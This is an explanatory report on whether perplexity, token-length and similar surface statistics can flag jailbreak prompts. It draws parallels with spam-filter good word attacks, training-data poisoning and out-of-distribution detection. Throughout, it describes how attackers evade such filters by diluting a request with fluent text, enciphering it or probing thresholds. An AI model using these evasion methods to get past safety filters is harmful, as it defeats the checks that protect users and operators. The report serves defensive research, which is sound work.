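# Can surface statistics of prompts reliably flag jailbreak attempts against adaptive attackers?

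## What surface statistics measure and how a detector is judged

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a large language model answer a request that it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, meaning that the attacker is a user of the system. Some are *fluent jailbreaks*, written in ordinary language, such as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. Others add an *adversarial suffix* after the harmful request. This is a string found by automated search, and it usually looks like gibberish. Others hide the request in a cipher or an encoding that the model can still read.

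Companies that offer language models to the public try to catch jailbreak prompts before the model answers. The most direct way is to have a second model read each prompt and judge what the user wants. A cruder way is to compute a *surface statistic*, which is a number based on the form of a prompt, such as its length or the predictability of its words, without judging its meaning. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classes such checks as "prompt detection", one of the defences that leave the protected model unchanged.

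Surface statistics are attractive mainly because they take little compute. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage filter in which a small model screens every exchange and a second model, which uses about three times as much compute, checks only what the small one flags. The second model sees roughly 10% of traffic, so the small one accounts for about 77% of the total compute. Both stages are trained models, but because the first check runs on every exchange, one that takes almost no compute is appealing.

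Ignoring meaning can also be an advantage. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) points out that a guard model may fail to interpret an enciphered request that the main model can interpret. A surface statistic avoids this failure because it doesn't depend on interpreting the request.

All such detectors rely on the assumption that attacks look unusual compared with ordinary prompts. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem *out-of-distribution detection*, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the data a system was built on.

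### The signals

The simplest signal is a prompt's length in characters or *tokens*, the units of text that a language model reads, usually a word or part of a word. Length is a weak signal on its own because a jailbreak template and a contract that a user pastes in for a summary can both run to hundreds of tokens.

*Characters per token* is nearly as simple. Most language models use a tokenizer that builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of bytes in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while strings that are rare in that text break into short fragments. Zychlinski and Kainan show the effect on a 613-character passage of English. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the original into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters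 per token. The best cut-off they found for that tokenizer was 2.92, which falls between the two. A service has to tokenize every prompt already, so computing this statistic requires only one extra division.

*Perplexity* takes more explaining. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity turns those probabilities into one number for the whole text:

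PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. The formula averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, flips the sign and exponentiates the result. Fluent text scores lower than gibberish.

In an example with invented probabilities, a model gives the five tokens of "See you later this week" probabilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. Their natural logarithms are −3.00, −1.61, −0.69, −1.39 and −0.92, which average −1.52, so the perplexity is exp(1.52), or about 4.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens at each step. The tokens of "lamp ) whose velvet seven" get probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.0001 and 0.001. Their logarithms average −7.83, and the perplexity is about 2,500.

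Perplexity depends mostly on the form of a text and very little on its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) demonstrates this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for scoring. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

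Perplexity also has no natural scale on which some value counts as suspicious. In Hugging Face's tutorial *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the large version of GPT-2 scores 19.4 or 16.4 on a standard Wikipedia test set, depending only on how much preceding text the model sees at each step. Four-word sentences give the model very little preceding text, which is probably why even the harmless one about the film scores above 100.

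The choice of scoring model also affects how well a detector works. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, reports that replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2 raised the false-alarm rate by about six percentage points, and that the heavily English-centred GPT-2 gave weaker and less stable estimates for other languages. A jailbreak filter that used such a model could easily treat people who write in other languages worse than those who write in English. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that harmless code, web addresses and mathematics also have naturally high perplexity.

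### Averages and windows

Perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a prompt, so a short strange passage can have little effect on the score of a long prompt. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes this problem for an attack that combines a template of about 500 tokens with a suffix of about 25. Suppose that the template reads like normal prose, with a perplexity of 15, and that the suffix is as strange as the gibberish above, at 2,500. Averaging the logarithms, with 500 tokens at 2.71 and 25 at 7.83, gives 2.95, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of exp(2.95), or about 19, which is similar to that of a Wikipedia page.

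The usual remedy is *windowed perplexity*, which computes perplexity over short stretches of the prompt and keeps the highest value. With ten-token windows, at least one window in this example falls entirely inside the suffix and scores about 2,500. Even a window that is half template and half suffix scores about 190, ten times the figure for the whole prompt. Windowing also works for characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan slide a five-token window along texts that mix plain and encoded passages.

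Scoring a prompt in windows produces more false positives, because a single odd stretch in a long innocent prompt is enough to get it flagged. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested plain and windowed filters on ordinary instructions, using five different models for scoring. On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of the instructions and the filter with ten-token windows flagged 8.9%. The best window size also depends on the attack. Ten tokens worked best for Jain and colleagues and twenty for Shi and colleagues.

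### Two kinds of error

A statistic becomes a detector once someone picks a *threshold*, the value beyond which the system flags a prompt. Jain and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain language, so all of those requests pass. The filter is meant to detect only the strange string that an attacker might add, and the model's safety training has to handle the plain request.

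At any threshold, a detector has a *detection rate* (also called recall or the true-positive rate), which is the share of attacks it flags, and a *false-positive rate*, which is the share of innocent prompts it flags. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of detectors for manipulated images, Carlini and Wagner (2017) note that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful if it never flags an innocent input, but worthless if it catches most attacks by flagging a large share of all inputs.

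Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, reports figures for this trade-off on WildJailbreak, a test set with 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 innocent ones in a similar style. The paper's fast detector is a trained classifier, but the same trade-off applies to any score.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 2,000) | Detection rate | Innocent prompts flagged (of 210) | False-positive rate |
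|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,778 | 88.9% | 14 | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 1,910 | 95.5% | 34 | 16.2% |

The lower threshold more than halves the number of missed attacks but more than doubles the number of false alarms. A ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the two rates at every possible threshold.

*Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. At the higher threshold it is 99% (1,778 of 1,792), almost entirely because attacks outnumber innocent prompts by nearly ten to one in the test set. Precision depends on the *base rate*, the share of all incoming prompts that are attacks. If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of about 12%.

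The tolerable false-positive rate depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. Jain and colleagues call it "untenable" to drop one benign query in ten. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. This has become a common yardstick, though Shi and colleagues describe even 1% as high. A much higher rate is tolerable when a flag only sends the prompt on for a closer check. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first stage escalates about a tenth of all traffic, while the second stage's threshold is set so that, on its own, it would flag only 0.1% of a sample of everyday chats.

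### Attackers who know about the detector

All these rates measure how a detector performs on one set of attacks, but attackers can change what they send. An *adaptive attacker* knows how the detector works, or can probe it, and designs the attack to evade it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that the section that tests a defence against such attackers is the most important in any paper that proposes one.

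Attackers differ first in what they know about the detector. An attacker with *full access* has the detector, including its parameters, and can score every draft before sending it. An attacker with *queries only* submits prompts and sees the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers who see numerical scores from those who see only the final output, which is much less informative. An attacker with *no knowledge* is unaware that a detector exists. Carlini and colleagues consider success against this attacker a bare minimum that doesn't show how a detector will perform against later attacks. Other attackers fall in between, such as one who knows the type of detector but not its parameters and trains a substitute to practise on.

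Security defenses are traditionally designed under Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that the attacker knows how the system works and that only a small, replaceable secret, such as a key, stays hidden. For language models, however, Jain and colleagues regard robustness against attackers with full access as an aspiration and prefer to assume that the detector's parameters stay secret, as is the case in commercial services.

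That assumption looks shaky for surface statistics. GPT-2 and many tokenizers are free to download, so an attacker who guesses the statistic can often compute something close to the detector's score. The threshold remains secret, but Carlini and colleagues consider a secret legitimate only if nobody can extract it by querying the system, and users can extract a threshold whenever they can tell which of their prompts the filter blocked. An attacker limited to queries is therefore closer to having full access here than with a large trained classifier.

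Attackers also differ in *budget*, the computing power, time and money they can spend. Jain and colleagues capped their attackers at 513,000 model evaluations. They argue that a cap is realistic because automated attacks on text take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. They also see value in a defence that multiplies the computation an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues disagree, arguing that a defence gives no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) does not count an increase in attack time from one second to ten as a gain in robustness.

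The cost argument has some force against a casual user, but it loses most of it when a successful attack can be reused, because the attacker then pays only once. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack on an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash at under ten dollars. They studied indirect attacks, in which the malicious text sits in an email or calendar entry that the model retrieves, and a single text worked across many conversations.

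### Why old attacks are a poor test

Many evaluations run the detector on a fixed collection of published jailbreaks instead of testing it against an adaptive attacker. Those prompts were collected because they once worked against some model. Most of their makers had no filter to get past, so they had no reason to avoid strange strings. A high detection rate on these prompts reflects how past attackers wrote when strange text carried no penalty.

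The error this causes can be very large. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences of various kinds, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Shi and colleagues found the same gap in their own product, Gemini. Of 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, 92% succeeded against that model, but only 18% succeeded against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. New attacks built against Gemini 2.5 then succeeded 94.6% of the time in one of the calendar scenarios. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without that second test.

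An attacker must get a prompt past the detector and also get the model to answer it. A suffix reworked until it reads smoothly may pass the detector but no longer work on the model. The fair measure is therefore the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden answer, with any filter in place counted as part of the system. An adapted prompt that passes the filter but that the model refuses counts as a failed attempt.

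### What "reliable" requires

A detector is reliable if, after attackers have adapted to it, it still catches a high share of working attacks at a false-positive rate its operator can tolerate. That rate is at most 1% for a filter that blocks prompts outright, but may be around 10% for one that sends them on for closer inspection.

There is no agreed threshold for a high detection rate. Catching 90% of jailbreak attempts is a lenient minimum, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of evading detection, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of evading it at least once. At a 99% detection rate, that chance would fall to about 10%.

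Any verdict that a detector is reliable is provisional. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because it requires that no attack works, and researchers can only report the attacks they tried. NIST adds that current evaluations may understate what people with more time, resources or luck could achieve. One successful adaptive attack shows that a detector is unreliable, but a failed attack is evidence of reliability only against attackers with no more knowledge or budget than the one tested.

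## Statistical spam filters and the good word attack

Email filters faced adaptive attackers about two decades before jailbreak detectors did. By 2004, many filters judged email largely by its words, and spammers had learned to pad their advertisements with words common in legitimate email, a tactic called the good word attack. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, note that most research on evading spam filters has focused on this attack.

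A filter that counts words is more sensitive to content than one that measures length or perplexity, but it ignores word order and doesn't analyze what sentences mean. Like the detectors in the previous section, it reduces a text to one number and compares that number with a threshold.

### How a filter adds up words

The most popular type at the time was the *naive Bayes* filter. During training it counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and it scores a new message by adding up logarithms:

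score = log [ P(spam) / P(legit) ] + Σ log [ P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legit) ]

The first term reflects the share of incoming mail that is spam. Each term in the sum is the weight of one word, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. If the score exceeds the threshold, the filter blocks the message.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and the threshold is 2. "Free" occurs in 20% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, so its weight is log 4, or 1.39. "Mortgage" occurs in 4% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, so its weight is log 8, or 2.08. A message with both words scores 3.47, and the filter blocks it. "Meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 8% of legitimate mail, so its weight is −2.08. Adding it to the message lowers the score to 1.39, and the filter lets the advertisement through with its original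 text intact.

The filter is "naive" because it treats words as independent within each type of mail. Each word therefore shifts the score by the same amount whatever else the message contains, so an attacker can easily add up the effects of different words.

A *maximum entropy* filter, better known today as logistic regression, also adds up word weights and compares the total with a threshold. It differs in training, which adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

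### Guessing good words and testing for them

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many words an attacker needs. They trained both types of filter on 500,000 messages labeled by volunteer Hotmail users and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May 2004.

They set the thresholds so that each filter flagged 10% of legitimate mail, ten times the usual 1%, although they attribute part of that rate to users who mislabelled messages or disagreed about what counts as spam. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to attack, probably because blocked spam needs a smaller change in score to pass a more lenient threshold. A filter set to 1% would presumably have been even easier to attack.

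To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any set of words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

An attacker who can't query the filter has to guess which words are good. Random dictionary words backfired because their average weight was positive, and adding about 132 of them would have moved the median spam message one unit further above the naive Bayes threshold. Most email was spam, and a lot of that spam contained random words, so an arbitrary word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail. The most frequent words in ordinary English lowered the score, but the attack needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the word list.

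The best guesses were words that are common in ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam. Against naive Bayes, 112 words from a list based on Reuters news articles were enough, and against maximum entropy, 149 words from a list based on Usenet discussions were enough. These figures slightly overstate how well the attack works without feedback, because an attacker wouldn't know which list to pick. The Reuters list, the best against naive Bayes, was the worst against maximum entropy, where it needed 735 words.

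An attacker who can query the filter doesn't have to guess which words are good. Once the attacker has a message that only just counts as spam, any added word that gets it delivered must have a negative weight. Lowd and Meek tested one search that collects any good words it finds and a longer one that looks for the strongest.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
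|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public text | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Search for any good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Search for the strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The weights of the 29 words must total −1, so they averaged about −0.034, meaning each word moved the median message an average of 3.4% of the way to the threshold. The 112 guessed words averaged about −0.009. Against the maximum entropy filter, the nine strongest words averaged −0.11.

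The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam at the same false-positive rate. But it was much easier to evade for an attacker who could query it, because training had put very large weights on the most informative features. The strongest sign of legitimate mail had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter. An attacker who could only guess rarely found these features and needed somewhat more words than against naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter to keep its weights smaller, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. Shrinking the weights further would have reduced accuracy on ordinary mail.

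The companion paper *Adversarial Learning* proved that the problem affects every filter that adds up fixed word weights. An attacker who sees only whether each message passes can always find a version that gets through with fewer than twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries needed stays manageable as the vocabulary grows. The proof doesn't carry over directly to perplexity, because each token's contribution depends on the tokens before it.

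Whether 60,000 queries is a lot depends on what the attacker gains. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

They also considered detecting the attack itself, since a list of unrelated words at the end of an advertisement is easy to recognise. They expected this to fail because an attacker could copy paragraphs rich in good words from the internet, or have a language model write sentences around the good words. They saw little promise in giving random wrong answers to confuse an attacker who queries the filter. The attacker could repeat each query and average the results, while ordinary users would have to put up with the extra errors.

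### Retraining

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was to retrain the filter on attacked messages. They divided their test mail into two halves, added good words to the spam in one half and used it as extra training data. Then they attacked the spam in the other half, adding up to 100 words to each message.

Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when attacked with ordinary good words and 87% less when attacked with the strongest ones. Maximum entropy blocked over 99% less in both cases. After retraining, only one of the four combinations of filter and word type showed a reduction, of 0.15%. In the other three, the filter blocked slightly more attacked spam than it had blocked ordinary spam before.

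This result is much weaker than it looks, because the words in both halves came from the same lists. Lowd and Meek tested recovery from a known attack. They didn't run their search again on the retrained filter to see how many queries it would take to find a new list. They write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, also found that retraining worked well, but warned that it does so only if attackers reuse the same good words. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) points to a similar limit for text-message spam. It reports that training on one kind of attack protects a filter well against similar attacks, but that the protection drops sharply against attacks that change how the characters are encoded.

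### Poisoned training data

Retraining also gives attackers a new way to manipulate the filter, because they wrote some of the new training data. In experiments by Jorgensen and colleagues, once the training spam contained enough good words, adding more of them to a message made the filter *more* likely to flag it. This helps catch spam, but it could also cause the filter to flag legitimate mail that contains the same words.

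Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) at the University of California, Berkeley, turned this effect into an attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. Their attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels them as spam, and the next round of training raises the spam score of every word in them. When each attack message contained 90,000 words from Usenet, making 1% of the training messages attack mail caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was larger than its share of messages suggests, because at 2% of messages, the attack mail contained over six times as many tokens as all the other mail together.

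A narrower version of the attack blocks one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words that the email will contain and sends spam full of them. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targeted emails.

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that measures how each new message affects the filter's accuracy on a small sample of mail and discards any message that seriously reduces it. In a preliminary test, it caught every broad attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. It couldn't detect the narrow attack, which targets an email that hasn't arrived yet.

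A jailbreak detector retrained on flagged prompts could have the same weakness. An attacker could raise its false-positive rate until the operator switches it off, without getting a single forbidden answer.

### Splitting messages into segments

Good word attacks work because the filter adds up the evidence from the whole email, so innocent text offsets the advertisement. Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a defence that didn't depend on having seen the attack before. Their filter divides each email into parts, scores them separately and treats the email as spam if any part looks like spam. Windowed perplexity applies the same idea to prompts.

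They tried several ways of dividing a message. The simplest cuts it in half. Another sorts the words into three groups, according to whether they are typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail or neutral, so that added good words end up in a group of their own. They tested these filters on 36,674 emails in chronological order, training on each batch and testing on the next. They added as many as 500 good words to half of the spam and adjusted the thresholds to keep precision at 90%.

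| Filter | Detection rate, no words added | Detection rate, 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Segments: two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Segments: words sorted by type | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Since only half of the spam contained added words, a detection rate of 50% means that nearly all of the altered messages got through.

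Splitting messages in half stopped helping once the attacker accounted for it. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the 500 words through the message instead of appending them, that filter's detection rate fell to 50.6%, and splitting gave no protection.

The filter that sorts words held up far better, and word position doesn't affect it. In a harsher test, the attacker knew the training data and added every useful good word to every spam message. The sorting filter still caught 74% of the spam, while the three conventional filters caught less than 6%. But its precision also fell, to 77%, and the researchers considered all of the filters defeated for practical purposes.

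The attacks on the sorting filter also only added words. Spammers were already disguising spam-like words, for instance by writing "vi@gra", but Jorgensen and colleagues left such disguises out of their study. A filter that relies on finding a group of spam-like words is an obvious target for this kind of attack.

The researchers also tried a filter that ignored good words altogether. It was immune to the attack, but it never caught more than 76% of spam, even when nobody was attacking it. Signs of legitimate mail are useful evidence, and a filter that doesn't use them loses much of its accuracy.

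Another filter in the study closely resembles a perplexity detector. It builds one compression model from spam and another from legitimate mail, and classifies each message by which model compresses it better. A model compresses text well when it predicts the text well, so this amounts to comparing two perplexities. The filter works on characters and handles misspelled words well. Its detection rate under the good word attack fell to 63% when Jorgensen and colleagues let it read 10,000 bytes of a message. It had seemed to resist the attack at first because it read only the first 2,500 bytes by default, and the added words came at the end.

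### Doubts about the attack in practice

John Graham-Cumming (2006), who wrote the spam filter POPFile, doubted that these attacks threatened real users. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, he observes that companies selling other kinds of filter tended to say that the attacks worked, while those selling Bayesian filters said that they didn't. In his own tests, adding random words got 0.04% of spam messages delivered. He found a set of words that worked, but only after sending 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a hidden image that let him detect whether it had been received. An email program that doesn't load remote images blocks this feedback. He also devised an attack that floods the filter with one-word spam messages to dilute its statistics, but it took 341,700 of them to get 101 advertisements through. He concluded that such attacks were real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

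His scepticism is well founded for a filter that runs on one person's computer and learns from that person's mail. Paul Graham, who popularised Bayesian spam filtering, had argued in 2002 that the most effective good words are the names of a user's friends and terms from the user's work, which spammers can't know. But Lowd and Meek attacked a filter trained on the mail of many users, so one list of words works on everybody. Feedback is also harder to cut off at a public email service, because a spammer can open an account and check what arrives. Jailbreak detectors usually resemble the shared filter, because they apply the same threshold to many users.

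### Reputation and authentication

Large email services came to rely heavily on evidence about the sender, which is harder to fake than wording. In *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014), Mike Hearn, who spent over four years on Gmail's abuse team, describes text patterns as a last resort. Spammers can easily evade them by varying the text, and they sometimes block legitimate mail. Gmail once discarded the mail of an Italian woman named Olivia Gradina because her name contains "viagra" if one ignores the space.

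Blocking the internet addresses that spam came from worked better, according to Hearn, because spammers had to pay for new ones. Gmail then calculated reputations for sending domains and later for other features, such as the links in a message. Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* that the company tracked how much spam came from each source, using automatic classification and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Mail from sources with a very low reputation went straight to the spam folder.

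Bad reputations also spread, so if a known bad link appeared in mail from an unknown address, the address acquired a bad reputation too. A spammer who changed everything except one detail could lose all the addresses and links in the campaign.

Reputation helps little if senders can impersonate others, so email services also adopted authentication. The SPF standard lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, and the DKIM standard adds a cryptographic signature. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after Google began to require some form of authentication. That figure mainly measures compliance with the new rule, and authenticated mail can still be spam.

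Google still analyses the text of emails to detect spam. Google (2023) reported that a new method of converting text into numbers for Gmail's classifier raised its spam detection rate by 38% over the previous version and cut false positives by 19.4%. But text is now one of several sources of evidence, so a spammer who finds the right words still has to get past the others.

These accounts come from current and former Google staff, and none shows how much each measure contributed. They also fit poorly with Kerckhoffs' principle. Hearn writes that spam filters depend heavily on keeping many of their features secret, and that this works well. Taylor and colleagues likewise advise against showing users their messages' spam scores, because spammers would use the scores to test their mail. Such secrecy is easier to maintain with hundreds of changing features than with a single published statistic.

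### Spammers and jailbreakers

Spam is a better model for jailbreaks than the manipulated images that dominated early research on attacks against machine learning. In most of that research, the attacker starts with a given picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a spammer can write any message that gets past the filter, as long as it still delivers the advertisement. Jailbreakers are similarly free to add, remove or rephrase anything, as long as the model still receives the request and answers it. A detector that averages or adds up the features of a whole prompt is therefore open to the same dilution with harmless text as a spam filter.

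Spam has very different economics from jailbreaking, though, because it depends on volume. Jorgensen and colleagues cite an estimate that a spammer selling a $50 product could make $25,000 with a response rate of 0.001%, which works out to 500 buyers among 50 million recipients. Sending that many messages gives the defender plenty of examples to learn from, and every blocked address costs the spammer money. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who can respond to an attack already under way has a significant advantage. A jailbreaker may need only one answer and may get it before anyone has collected a second example. Missing one spam message in a thousand is an excellent result for a spam filter, but that miss rate may be too high for a detector meant to prevent even a single dangerous answer.

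Suspending accounts puts some pressure on jailbreakers, as it did on spammers. Hearn says that Gmail's defences against automated sign-ups quadrupled the black-market price of its accounts, to about ten times that of Hotmail's. But suspensions mainly hurt people who need many accounts or attempts, and do little against someone who already has a working prompt.

Spam filters also get help from recipients, who don't want the advertisements and report them. The person who receives a jailbroken answer is the attacker, who has no reason to report it. The closest parallel in Gilmer and colleagues' paper is the illegal streaming of a boxing match, where the pirate crops or distorts the video to evade a copyright detector and viewers willingly put up with the changes.

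A spammer, by contrast, needs a message that people will read and act on. When spammers broke up their links to hide them from filters and asked readers to put them back together, many readers couldn't or wouldn't, and profits fell. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, describe the human reader as a second layer of defence. They added good words to spam and tested it on filters built from the language models GPT-2 and BERT. Every message got through when the good words came first, but the filters read only 32 tokens, so the added words may have pushed the advertisement past that limit. Even when such a message gets through, its opening string of unrelated words is likely to put readers off.

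A prompt only has to make sense to the model, not persuade a person, so its author can bury the request in pages of irrelevant text or write it in a cipher.

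## Out-of-distribution detectors under attack

A perplexity filter is an out-of-distribution detector. It flags any input that looks too different from normal data, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. Researchers had spent years building and breaking such detectors, mostly for images, before anyone used one against jailbreaks.

An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of ten labels to every image, even an image that shows none of them. A detector is supposed to catch these unfamiliar inputs, or *outliers*. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that must hand control to its driver when it meets an unfamiliar scene. The paper distinguishes shifts in the meaning of the data, such as a new kind of object, from shifts in its form, such as a new style. In those terms, a fluent jailbreak mostly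 shifts the meaning, while an adversarial suffix mostly shifts the form.

### How detectors score an input

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any label. The detector flags the image if this score is too low. ODIN, a well-known refinement, flattens the probabilities and adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises confidence, which helps to separate outliers from normal images. Developers train a *confidence-calibrated classifier* on artificial outliers so that it spreads its probability evenly over all the labels when it receives an outlier.

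Other detectors measure distance from the training data. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers before it picks a label, and similar images usually get similar numbers. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a new image's numbers lie from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how widely that class spreads in each direction. A relative version subtracts the image's distance from the centre of all the training data.

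A detector can also use a generative model, which learns how probable different inputs are, and flag any input with a low likelihood. A perplexity filter does this for text, since high perplexity means a low average likelihood per token. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) tested this method by fine-tuning GPT-2 on one set of texts and using its perplexity to recognise texts from elsewhere. A jailbreak filter that uses an off-the-shelf language model skips the fine-tuning, so it compares each prompt with that model's training text, which may differ a lot from the prompts a service normally receives.

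Most of these studies report the area under the ROC curve, or *AUROC*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to rate outliers as more normal than normal inputs. AUROC covers all thresholds, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

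### When outliers are more likely than normal data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that generative models often assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like their training data, even without an attacker. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image, just as lower perplexity means more likely text. The training photographs averaged 3.386 and the house numbers 2.389. A detector based on this score would have passed the house numbers and flagged some of the photographs it was supposed to recognise.

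The same thing happened when Glow was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Two other kinds of generative model gave similar results, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text token by token. Averaging five separately trained models didn't help.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the problem to how much the images vary. For a simplified version of Glow, and for two sets of images with the same average, the relationship in one dimension is roughly:

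difference in average log-likelihood ≈ ½ × curvature × (variance of outliers − variance of training data)

The curvature describes how the log-likelihood bends around the average image. It is negative here because likelihood falls as an image moves away from that average. If the outliers vary less than the training data, the bracket is negative too, so the product is positive and the outliers have the higher likelihood. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Consistent with the formula, making an image greyer raised its likelihood. Images of a single uniform colour scored 0.589 bits per dimension, which makes them far more likely than the average photograph.

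The most likely input can still be a very unusual one. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but when you actually toss the coin 1,000 times, you will nearly always get around 600 heads.

This suggests flagging inputs with unusually high or low likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes such a test, which checks whether a batch of inputs has about the likelihood typical of normal data. The test failed in some cases. When the model was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, CIFAR photographs came closer to the typical value than new photographs of faces did, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR photographs without also rejecting the faces.

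Language models have a similar weakness. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that repetition greatly increases a text's probability and easily fools a perplexity detector. Although repetitive text is unusual, it is also very predictable.

The study also found that perplexity generally detected differences in form better than differences in subject. In twelve comparisons, the familiar and unfamiliar texts differed mainly in form, as with reviews of films and reviews of businesses. Perplexity had an AUROC between 68.0% and 98.9% and beat classifier confidence in all but one. In two other comparisons, the texts came from the same source but covered new subjects. Perplexity's AUROC was 60.2% for news stories and 75.4% for encyclopedia entries, compared with 78.9% and 88.8% for classifier confidence. This suggests that perplexity should work better against gibberish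 suffixes than against fluent jailbreaks.

A simple word-counting classifier trained on examples of the unfamiliar texts beat perplexity in all fourteen comparisons. When examples of attacks are available, a detector that doesn't use them loses some accuracy.

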